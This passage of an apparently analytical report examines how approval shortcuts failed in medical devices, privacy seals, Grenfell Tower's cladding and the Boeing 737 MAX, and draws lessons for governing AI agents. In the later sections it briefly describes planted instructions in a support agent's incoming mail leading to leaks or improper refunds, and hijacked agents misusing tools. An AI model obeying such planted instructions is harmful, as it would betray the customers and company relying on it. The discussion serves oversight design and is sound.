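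The GAO counted 228 Class III devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007, although this high-risk class was meant for premarket approval. They made up about 2% of 510(k) clearances, but Class III devices were 13 of the 80 devices (16%) in Zuckerman's 510(k) group. Using the quicker route for high-risk devices therefore seems to be a large source of trouble, although these devices would have been riskier than average under any review. Zuckerman and colleagues suggested that premarket approval might have found some of the risks sooner, but the review's summary adds that the trials may have been too small to reveal them. The GAO concluded that the FDA should either reclassify such devices or require full approval.

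### Copying from a recalled device

A manufacturer can get a medical device cleared by showing only that it resembles an earlier one, called the predicate, and the new device can then serve as a predicate itself. Small differences can add up along this chain, and a flaw can pass from one product to the next. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examines 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, including Mersilene Mesh, which had 183. The FDA's website had no clinical data for any of the 11. Two were on sale before the modern device law, so the site had no safety data for them. Six had no public summary, and the summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results.

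FDA rules let manufacturers use a device as a predicate even if it has had a Class I recall, the most serious kind. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Krumholz and colleagues, 2023) identified 156 devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be traced, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. In the same study, later devices based on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices based on matched predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

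This may be due partly to copied flaws and partly to the type of product. If infusion pumps fail more often than other devices, a new pump is more likely both to have a recalled predicate and to be recalled itself, even if its maker copied nothing faulty. Matching should reduce this problem, but it can't remove differences that the database doesn't record.

In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2023) studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, a much larger group. By the end of 2020, 11.4% had a recall in one of the two more serious classes. The probability was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices that cited at least three predicates with ongoing recalls than for devices that cited none. But only 0.8% of devices cited that many, so if these citations caused the whole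 difference, banning the practice would have prevented about 26 of the 4,007 recalls.

Everhart's team also found that devices citing more predicates had more recalls. An increase of one standard deviation in the number cited was associated with a rise of 1.25 percentage points in recall risk, about a tenth of the average risk. This is one of the few large datasets that bear on combining approved parts, since a manufacturer can cite different predicates for different features. The effect is small, and the explanation may be that complicated devices have both more predicates and more ways to fail.

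The FDA has moved slowly. Its non-binding draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), would encourage manufacturers to choose predicates without a design-related recall. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the draft as "under construction", separately from the guidance the agency planned to finish that year. The FDA had earlier considered publishing a list of devices cleared on the basis of old predicates, but it dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that some old implants have a long record of safe use. Everhart's figures support that decision, because devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls.

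### What full review missed

*Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) tracks 193 devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 68 of them, or 35%, had a serious recall by July 2025. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, while the main trials followed patients for a median of six to nine months. Causes that existed before the device went on sale accounted for 72% of recalls, so a perfect reviewer could in principle have caught many of these problems.

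Most features of the devices and their trials did not predict which devices would fail. The FDA's own judgment was a partial exception. Of the devices that the FDA had required manufacturers to keep studying after approval, 40% had serious recalls, against 23% of the others. The reviewers apparently had some idea which devices were risky, even though they approved them. A company could similarly monitor an agent more closely after launch if its reviewer had doubts about approving it.

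Devices also change after approval, so the one a patient receives may be quite different from the one in the original trial. By Emergo's count, the FDA approved 2,210 supplements to premarket approvals in 2025, more than 50 for every original approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* links each additional supplement per year to a 28% higher risk of recall. The changes do not necessarily cause the recalls, since manufacturers may be fixing devices that already had problems.

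The short record for AI-enabled devices supports the same conclusion. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* finds that most of the recalls involved products without clinical validation. It suggests clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This approach would suit agents well, since a company can collect usage data within weeks.

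Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm in all these studies. A recall happens only if someone notices the fault and acts on it, and manufacturers may watch a heart implant more closely than a simple tool. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) also calls on the FDA to address limitations in its oversight of the recall process. The studies show that both routes miss many faults, but they don't show how many more the FDA would have caught by giving the 510(k) devices full review.

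### A seal that marked the wrong sites

TRUSTe was the best-known organisation selling privacy seals to websites. Sites that paid up to $7,999 a year, described their own practices and agreed to follow TRUSTe's rules could display the seal where customers registered or paid. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines whether the certified sites deserved more trust than other sites.

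Edelman used ratings of about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on a virtual computer and looked for spyware. By these tests, 50 of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with forms or downloads.

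One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered free gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. Another member, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that could install itself without consent and disguise itself as a printer driver. At the time, TRUSTe's rules prohibited neither excessive email nor spyware. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because SiteAdvisor rated sites on conduct that TRUSTe had never promised to check. Edelman replies that users cared about the conduct and took the seal as a general sign of good business. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

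TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying its process was rigorous, 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and every successful applicant had to make changes first. But these figures don't show whether TRUSTe rejected the right applicants. In the earlier example of a $20,000 certificate, a careless company stayed away only if its chance of wrongly passing was below one in three, so an 88% pass rate would deter very few such companies.

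TRUSTe also rarely withdrew a seal, revoking two certificates in ten years. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and found that none had led TRUSTe to require a change to a member's practices. The share of members that were untrustworthy rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006, which fits the idea that early, respectable members gave the seal a good reputation that worse sites then exploited. Edelman had to judge past members by their later conduct, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

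A rival seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, did better. An applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints, and staff evaluated it against about three dozen rules. Of the 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample, 3 (1%) were untrustworthy. This could be luck, because at the 2.5% rate for uncertified sites, a sample of that size would contain three or fewer untrustworthy sites about 7% of the time. In the comparison limited to sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate was slightly unfavorable to BBBOnLine, though not significantly so.

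BBBOnLine's careful review was slow and left a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the program to new applicants. BBBOnLine's Reliability seal, which involved less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members, but Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the Privacy members. The two seals also certified different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scrutiny.

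### Certification with legal force

TRUSTe's ordinary seal gave a website no legal protection, but certification under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) can. The act requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, and it lets the FTC approve private certification programs as safe harbors for companies that follow their guidelines. Those guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule does, and each program must assess its members every year.

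TRUSTe ran one of these programs in addition to its ordinary seals. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications of companies between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2017 TRUSTe also settled with New York's attorney general over inadequate checks for tracking software on children's websites. These failures were in repeat checks, which cost money every year and bring in no new members.

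The FTC first removed a certifier from its approved list in August 2021, when the safe-harbor system was about two decades old. The certifier, Aristotle International, withdrew from the program after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough. A regulator that approves certifiers instead of websites has far fewer organisations to watch, but it may learn very little about the websites.

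The FTC's 2025 amendments are meant to correct this. Each program must now publish a list of its certified members. It must also send the FTC more information, including complaints about members and any disciplinary action, and report every three years on its business model and its technical means of checking compliance. The public lists may be the most useful change. Edelman could test TRUSTe and BBBOnLine only because both published their members, and outsiders can now run similar tests on children's sites. The main conflict of interest remains, since a program can still charge the companies it certifies.

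### What the better schemes did differently

The quick routes for wetlands and devices took between a fifth and two-fifths as long as full review, depending on the year and how the time was measured. Because the quick routes handle easier cases, moving a given project from full review to a quick route would save less time than this difference suggests. None of the records separates new activity from activity that would have happened anyway. Most landowners use general permits, but that would be expected if most projects are small.

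TRUSTe is the only one of these schemes whose approved group did worse than the comparable unapproved group. It relied largely on applicants' own statements, and it lost income if it refused them. BBBOnLine also charged its members, so the fee alone can't explain the difference. BBBOnLine's additional evaluation probably mattered more. For the support agent, this is a reason to ask for independent evidence that an employee reads every draft, such as a log of how long each one stayed open.

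The 510(k) record is a reason not to approve an agent because it resembles the last one. Suppose a company approves an agent that drafts replies, then a similar one that also adds notes to customer accounts, then a third that changes addresses. Each step may look minor, but the third agent could let a thief redirect a customer's parcels. The Corps avoids this gradual expansion by comparing each project with a written permit, which it must renew at least every five years. Reviewers should likewise always compare a new agent with the written text of the approved pattern, which would need renewal far more often than a permit.

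When something goes wrong, the approval also has to change. The Army Corps of Engineers can suspend a nationwide permit in one region or require individual review for a single project. The FDA, in contrast, still lets manufacturers use a device as the basis for clearing a new one after the most serious kind of recall. A company that finds a leak in one support agent should suspend the pattern for new agents until it knows whether the pattern caused the leak. It should then check every agent already running under that pattern.

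It can do that only if it has a list of them. The Corps exempted small shoreline walls from registration, but there is little reason to exempt even the safest agent patterns, because registration could be automatic at launch and cost almost nothing.

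## Accident inquiries: approved elements combined outside AI

Recall and permit records show how often approved things go wrong but seldom show why. Investigators have reconstructed three failures in unusual detail: DePuy's ASR hip implant, the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London, and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. In each case, people relied on an earlier approval to cover something different from what anyone had examined.

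These cases can't give a failure rate, because approvals that turn out well don't lead to public inquiries. The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft that US regulators first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Regulators had approved the earlier versions by amending the same certificate. Airliners in general have a very good safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, gives a worldwide rate of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

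What the cases can show is how an approval stops matching the thing it covers. Three mechanisms appear in them:

- **Small steps that add up.** Each version closely resembles the last, but nobody compares the newest with the original.
- **Evidence moved to a new setting.** People treat a test of one assembly, or experience in one place, as proof about another.
- **Later change outside the original assessment.** Designers alter something after the safety analysis, and nobody reopens the analysis.

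### A hip with 95 ancestors

An artificial hip consists of a ball and a socket. In hip resurfacing, the surgeon keeps most of the patient's bone and caps it with metal. In a total replacement, the surgeon removes the top of the thigh bone and fits a stem with a ball on it. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, sold a version of its ASR hip implant for each operation. According to Healio (2010), DePuy introduced the resurfacing system in 2003 but had approval for it only outside the United States. It launched the ASR XL, the version for total replacements, worldwide in 2004.

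The ASR XL was a modular system. An FDA recall entry lists metal balls 57 to 63 millimetres wide, sleeves that fit the balls to existing DePuy stems, and one-piece metal cups.

The FDA required premarket approval for the resurfacing version because the technique was new, and it asked DePuy for a clinical study. The ASR XL needed only 510(k) clearance, which depends on resemblance to devices already on sale. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traced the chain of resemblance back and found 95 different devices in it. A manufacturer could also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so a new hip could have a cup like one product's and a ball like another's even if no patient had ever received the two together.

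Suppose each new implant in such a chain has a ball 5% wider than the one before. After ten steps the ball is 63% wider, but a reviewer who compares each implant only with the previous one sees a 5% change each time and has no reason to object.

The Australian joint registry, which records hip operations and any repeat surgery, reported high failure rates for the ASR from 2007, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. The two metal surfaces wore against each other and released tiny particles into the patient's blood. Within five years, surgeons had to replace 10.9% of the resurfacing version, compared with 4% of other resurfacing hips, according to registry figures cited in *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*. At the hospital that paper studied, the rate for ASR implants was 16.7% after an average of five years.

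DePuy withdrew both versions in August 2010, three years after the first Australian warning. It cited British registry data showing that about 12% of the resurfacing hips and 13% of the ASR XL hips needed repeat surgery within five years. In a statement reported by Healio, DePuy said earlier data had shown the ASR performing in line with similar implants. The company had already decided in 2009 to discontinue it, and gave falling demand as one reason. RAPS (2013) cited a Bloomberg report from the first of nearly 10,000 expected trials, according to which Johnson & Johnson changed its approval criteria after the implant failed testing.

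The British figures also suggest that the ASR XL probably failed mainly because of its large metal ball and metal cup, rather than the way DePuy joined them to an older stem. The resurfacing version has the same ball and cup but no conventional stem, and it failed at almost the same rate. The ASR is therefore better evidence about approving devices because they resemble earlier ones than about approved parts that become dangerous together.

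DePuy could see the whole hip, and so could the FDA's reviewers, who had an application for the complete system. The FDA reviewed the device individually, but mainly to determine whether it resembled earlier ones. Ardaugh and colleagues argued that flaws in this process kept the FDA from noticing the high failure rates of metal-on-metal hips, according to Citeline's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*.

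Fuller review did keep the resurfacing version off the US market, but it might have missed the problem if DePuy had finished a trial. A trial would need about 220 patients in each group, followed for five years, to distinguish a 10.9% failure rate from a 4% one with the usual statistical reliability. Most of the trials that Mooghali and colleagues examined were far shorter. Blood tests for metal might have given an earlier sign, but only if someone had required them.

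In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for total hips with a metal ball and a metal socket, which closed the route the ASR XL had used. The rule probably prevented little harm, because surgeons had already largely stopped using these hips.

There is better evidence for monitoring implants after approval. Researchers tested whether statistical methods could identify components that manufacturers later recalled, using data on 74,520 hip operations in a US registry. The methods identified the ASR cup with its large ball but missed three other recalled components, which few patients in the registry had received. Registries can reveal a bad pairing even if each part does well elsewhere, because they record which cup a surgeon used with which ball.

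### The certificate for Grenfell Tower's panels

On June 14, 2017, a fire in one flat spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower. It killed 72 people and was the worst residential fire in the UK since the Second World War, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024). A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in Reynobond 55 PE, a panel with two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily.

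Arconic, the manufacturer, marketed the panel in Britain with a certificate that the British Board of Agrément (BBA) issued in January 2008. Heath, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28*, calls the BBA the UK construction industry's most trusted certifier. Builders could rivet the panel flat to a wall or have it folded into a cassette, a shallow tray that hangs from rails. Building, a trade magazine, reports that the riveted form was rated Euroclass B for fire, good enough for use above 18 metres, but the cassette form failed its test "disastrously". Arconic gave the BBA only the riveted results, and the BBA certified both forms as Euroclass B.

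Grenfell Tower's panels were cassettes, made of the same material as the panels in the successful test but in a different shape. This is close to the simplest case of applying evidence outside the setting it came from. Arconic's president denied deliberate concealment and argued that the BBA could have found out about the cassette test in an audit. That defence is weak, but the BBA also failed, because it certified a form of the panel for which it had no results.

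According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (September 2024), Arconic sent the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, in April 2014, and Harley passed it to Rydon, the main contractor, and Studio E, the architects. Arconic sold flat sheets to a fabricator, which folded them into cassettes and sold them to Harley. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had tested the flat sheets as they left Arconic's factory to British or European fire standards. The sheets' fire performance depended partly on what the fabricator did with them, which Arconic did not control.

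The panels were also only one layer of the wall. In the British test for complete walls, BS 8414, a laboratory builds a mock-up several storeys high, lights a fire against it and measures how the flames spread. The result applies only to the wall tested. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, had passed the test with a wall faced with fibre-cement panels. It had also put fire-resistant boards in that wall and did not mention them in its marketing. At Grenfell the same insulation sat behind panels with a polyethylene core, and nobody had tested that combination.

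So even a test of a whole assembly can mislead people if they remember it as a test of one product. Anyone relying on it at Grenfell would have had to compare the tested wall with the tower's wall, layer by layer. Grange (2024), a barrister's summary of the Inquiry's findings, lists reliance on BS 8414 tests among the problems. Another is the lack of test evidence for the effectiveness of cavity barriers, the strips that are supposed to stop fire from rising through the gap behind the panels. Grange concludes that a fire engineer needs to assess the building as a whole.

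The Grenfell Tower refurbishment had such engineers. The firm Exova wrote in a draft strategy that the work would not make external fire spread worse. It promised to confirm this in a later version but never produced one. The council's building-control officers also had to check this particular project against the Building Regulations, and Grange reports that the Inquiry found "serious failings" in their work. The finished walls broke the basic legal requirement to adequately resist the spread of fire.

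Grenfell had case-by-case review, but it failed, partly because the reviewers relied on the same product certificates as everyone else. Heath reports that contractors and building-control officers told the Inquiry they had trusted the products because of their BBA certificates.

The evidence also shows how a second check can add almost nothing. A council officer agreed to assess a building product for LABC, which represents council building-control teams, partly because he knew there would be a second check. The second reviewer later testified that he would probably not have looked beyond the BBA certificate. Two independent reviewers who each miss one dangerous product in ten would both miss only one in a hundred, but reviewers who rely on the same certificate will both miss any mistake in it.

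England has since moved towards fuller individual review. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, the new Building Safety Regulator must approve the design of any residential block at least 18 metres or seven storeys high before work starts. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building, but in 2025 many developers waited more than twice as long. The safety benefit is harder to measure than the delay because fires like Grenfell are so rare. An early sign of that benefit would be the number of dangerous designs the regulator rejects that council officers would have passed.

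### What a new 737 inherits

In 2011, Boeing chose to update the 737 after Airbus launched a rival with more efficient engines. An industry analyst estimated that putting new engines on the existing design would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. Updating was attractive partly because an updated aircraft inherits approvals from the existing design.

Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed areas of an aircraft, and any areas the changes affect, meet the applicable safety rules, which are normally the current ones. The FAA doesn't reassess the rest of the aircraft. Boeing's proposal for the 737 MAX listed 201 significant changes from the previous model.

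The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, and if the nose rises too far, the aircraft stalls. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

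The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected them, so they fell outside the review. But their readings affected one of the changes, MCAS. A false reading could already set off misleading warnings, and with MCAS it could also push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule did not cover this kind of interaction. It recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change".

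On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, the programme's leaders let MCAS act at low speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. About three hours after they approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure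 could not establish whether the pilot knew.

Boeing's engineers had based their safety assessment on Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. They added the low-speed function in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment.

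Some of the assessment's assumptions were also poor. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so by then it would have moved only a little over 1 degree. If the pilot did nothing, a single activation could reach the new 2.5-degree limit in about nine seconds, and MCAS could then activate again. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction to expect, and the review team found no studies that supported the figure. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

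Boeing analyzed only the worst case of sensor failure, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Engineers already rated this case catastrophic, and adding MCAS could not make the rating worse, so they left the analysis unchanged. But MCAS had made a single false reading dangerous, and single failures are far more common than double ones. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights.

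Another calculation made the risk look smaller than it was. To meet a target of one in 10 million for a hazardous MCAS failure, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by the one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions. A system that failed once in 10,000 could then meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was a tool for choosing test flights. The multiplication would also be wrong if the sensor failed, because a false reading could make MCAS act as though the aircraft were in a steep climb during normal flight.

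Boeing's engineers also took false reassurance from a military tanker based on the 767. It already had a version of MCAS, which is partly why they did not see the system as new. The tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, with limited power, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX had none of these protections by the time the FAA certified it.

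### Who could have seen the whole aircraft

The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX individually for about five years. But by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for all the company's airliners, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.

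The information that reached the FAA was scattered. Two certification plans covered MCAS, and different groups heard about different parts of it. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers on difficult points of the certification, but none dealt specifically with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have required an issue paper on it and discovered how far the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's controls. This judgement is made with hindsight but is plausible, because the staff would only have needed to ask what the system could do and what it relied on.

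Boeing also had a reason not to draw attention to MCAS. In 2013 its employees noted that if they emphasised it as a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA's interests accepted the plan. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new. Both accounts can be true, because a company can disclose a change and still describe it in a way that makes a full review less likely. A team could similarly word its application so that a risky AI agent seems to fit a pre-approved pattern.

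After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, so that one false reading could no longer trigger it. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA listed the reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated activations of MCAS as the second. The redesign removes the original weakness, and engineers can test that directly. Accident statistics are a much slower test. To be 95% confident that the redesigned aircraft crashes less than once in 2.5 million flights, regulators would need about 7.5 million flights without a crash.

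### What would have caught each mechanism

The mechanisms were not equally important in all three cases:

| | ASR XL hip | Grenfell Tower | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps that add up | 95 devices in its ancestry | Not a main cause | 12th derivative since 1967 |
| Evidence moved to a new setting | Resemblance used in place of trials | Riveted result applied to cassettes | Reassurance from the tanker's MCAS |
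| Later change outside the assessment | Not a main cause | Exova never confirmed its early advice | MCAS extended after Revision C |

Comparing each new version with a fixed standard would catch small changes that add up, but it would not have helped at Grenfell, where the standard was fine and the evidence belonged to a different product. To catch evidence being reused in this way, checkers need a record of exactly what the testers examined. For the support agent that drafts replies, a test report should give the model version, the tools, the kind of mail and the kind of account records. A checker could then see that a result from an office with short, tidy records is weak evidence for one where staff type long free-text notes.

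The unchanged sensor on the 737 MAX suggests that a reviewer of any new tool also has to ask which existing parts can influence it. Suppose a company lets the support agent issue refunds. The agent reads its inbox exactly as before, so a review of the change and its effects might skip the inbox. But a stranger's email could now lead to an improper refund as well as a bad draft.

A rule should determine which later changes reopen the assessment, and it shouldn't depend on whether the people making a change think it matters. Boeing's engineers considered the low-speed version of MCAS and misjudged it. A numerical rule would have been harder to dismiss, since the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser had risen about fourfold. A company could require a new review whenever a team raises an agent's spending limit by more than half, even if the team considers the increase routine.

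The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that regulators evaluate every change at the level of the whole aircraft, with the depth of the assessment in proportion to the change's impact. Scaling the depth is sensible because a full reassessment after every small change would remove most of the benefit of inherited approval. But someone has to estimate the impact before the assessment, and that person should probably not be on the team that wants the change approved.

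## Paved roads in companies and government: practice and surveys

A software team may change its product every day, so even a short review of each change can become the main source of delay. Software companies have responded by building approved routes that teams can follow without asking anyone. Similarly, the US government lets agencies reuse a single security assessment of a cloud service. Both practices began before companies used AI agents widely, and there are some useful figures on their speed but very few on harm.

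### Netflix's ten-minute application

Netflix's security engineers wanted to simplify reviews for "Studio in the Cloud", the company's software for film and television production, and make the applications safer. In *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale*, a talk about this work, Thomas (2022) said that developers faced too many requirements and that checklists made the problem worse. The engineers looked for one measure that would lower an application's overall risk, and chose authentication (verifying who is using it). If only logged-in users can reach an application, a stranger has far fewer ways to exploit a mistake in its code.

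Netflix put this protection into a shared gateway called Wall-E, so teams didn't have to build their own. Developers also had reasons besides security to use good security tools. According to tl;dr sec, a newsletter that summarised a talk by Netflix's application security team, the standard login library was easy to debug and kept good logs of who was using an application, which helped developers support their customers.

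A Netflix team could go from an empty code repository to a working, authenticated application on the internet in under ten minutes, usually without a manual security review. *The Show Must Go On* (Hasnain, 2021) quotes Netflix's estimate that this saved developers "days, if not weeks" on each application. The estimate of time saved is more useful than the ten-minute figure, because a newly created application doesn't do anything yet. But the saving comes partly from automatic setup, not just from lighter review. The estimate is for typical applications with no unusual security complications, and neither figure measures how secure the applications were.

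Thomas explains that a reviewer could safely skip these applications because a good paved road produces "invariants", facts that hold for every application built on it, along with evidence that they hold. If every request has to pass through the gateway, a reviewer knows that each application has a login check without opening its code. A written rule telling teams to add a login check would give the reviewer much less assurance, since some teams would get it wrong.

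For the support agent, the template with no sending tool would provide such an invariant. A login check would help much less, because it can't stop instructions planted in incoming mail. Netflix's road solves the main problem of an ordinary web application, but a company that copied it for its agents would still have to deal with planted instructions, which are the main problem for an agent.

### Teams that need to leave the road

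Security staff at Netflix also had to limit each running application to the permissions it needed, a principle called least privilege. Travis McPeak, a security engineer at Netflix, argued that working out those permissions by hand in advance becomes impractical as applications grow more complex and change faster, and that a central gatekeeper would slow teams down. Netflix instead combined automation with data on how applications behaved.

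The same method would suit agents. A company could give a new agent ten tools in a test environment, see that it used four of them in a month, and remove the other six. This would reduce the damage a hijacked agent could do, though the remaining four tools might still be dangerous in combination. The method also isn't easy to get right, and Thomas lists Netflix's first two attempts to implement least privilege among the projects that did not go well.

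Another failure was a secure data-storage service that didn't solve the problem developers actually had. Thomas also warns of "paved roads next to steep cliffs", where teams whose work has to be different quickly feel abandoned. Organizations also have to decide who is responsible when such a team has a security failure. If the security staff still have to clean up after everyone who chose another route, they may end up running two systems and saving little time.

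In an infrastructure security talk published by InfoQ, a Netflix speaker described giving separate cloud accounts to teams that needed unusually broad permissions. The speaker compared this separation to a firebreak, because a team can work freely in its own account and a mistake there is less likely to spread. A company could do the same with an agent that fits no approved pattern by running it in an account that holds only copies of the few records it needs. This would also speed up case-by-case review, because the reviewer would have fewer possible outcomes to consider.

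### Standard changes and approval boards

In IT departments, managers approve some routine changes in advance, such as renewing a server's security certificate. These are called standard changes. Other changes may have to go through the most formal kind of case-by-case review, in which a change advisory board, a group of people outside the team, decides whether the change can go ahead.

*Streamlining change approval*, by DORA, a research programme now at Google, reports the 2019 results of its survey of software teams. Approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with slower delivery, and DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had reported that teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and were slower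 to restore service after a failure, while their rate of failed changes was no different.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure. If a team releases changes one at a time, 2% of its releases will fail. If it has to wait for a monthly board meeting and releases 20 changes together, about 33% of its releases will fail. Some of this increase comes only from counting failures per release, since the team has made the same number of mistakes. But after a failed release, engineers have to search 20 changes for the cause instead of one.

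These results don't prove that boards are useless. A bank is more likely to have a board than a small games company, and its changes are probably riskier. If a board cut the bank's failure rate from 20% of changes to 10%, a survey comparing the bank with a games company that had no board and a 10% failure rate would show no benefit.

DORA recommends that a teammate review each change while automated tests check for faults. Its alternative to the board therefore still includes individual review, but moves it closer to people who understand the work. DORA warns that board members far removed from a change may not see its implications, and that putting every change through the same process leaves too little time for the risky ones.

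The board would remain for other jobs, such as telling teams about each other's changes and coordinating them. These may be a board's most valuable jobs at a company with many agents. In the earlier example, one approved agent wrote tickets that another approved agent sent to a stranger, and neither team's reviewer had much reason to look at both. A board that was told about every new connection could notice the shared queue, even if it no longer approved anything.

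DORA also found that teams did better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved, even if the process stayed the same. Part of the benefit of a written pattern may therefore come from telling people the rules. A company that keeps case-by-case review could get that benefit by publishing its criteria and the usual waiting time.

### Reusing a government security assessment

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services for US government agencies, so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. The law that governs it describes a "standardized, reusable approach", according to FedRAMP. An agency that builds a system on an authorised service inherits the controls that assessors have already examined. For example, it doesn't need to inspect the locks at the provider's data centre, but it still has to decide which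 of its employees can open which files, and the shared assessment doesn't check that decision.

For a long time, the assessment was the slow part of FedRAMP authorisation. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees FedRAMP, estimated that an authorisation took about five weeks under the new FedRAMP 20x process, compared with an average of over a year in 2024 (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). FedRAMP 20x relies more on automation and tests each service against a set of security indicators.

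The five-week figure is an estimate from the first few months of a pilot for low-impact systems, where a breach would do limited damage. By September 2025, that pilot had produced 12 authorisations from 26 submissions. A second pilot, for moderate-impact systems, began on November 18, 2025, and the first services received authorisation on March 6, 2026, more than 15 weeks later (FedRAMP, 2026). Of the 14 qualifying submissions, 8 had succeeded by April 27. The 15 weeks included some preparation by the providers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they give reason not to assume that a moderate-impact service takes five weeks.

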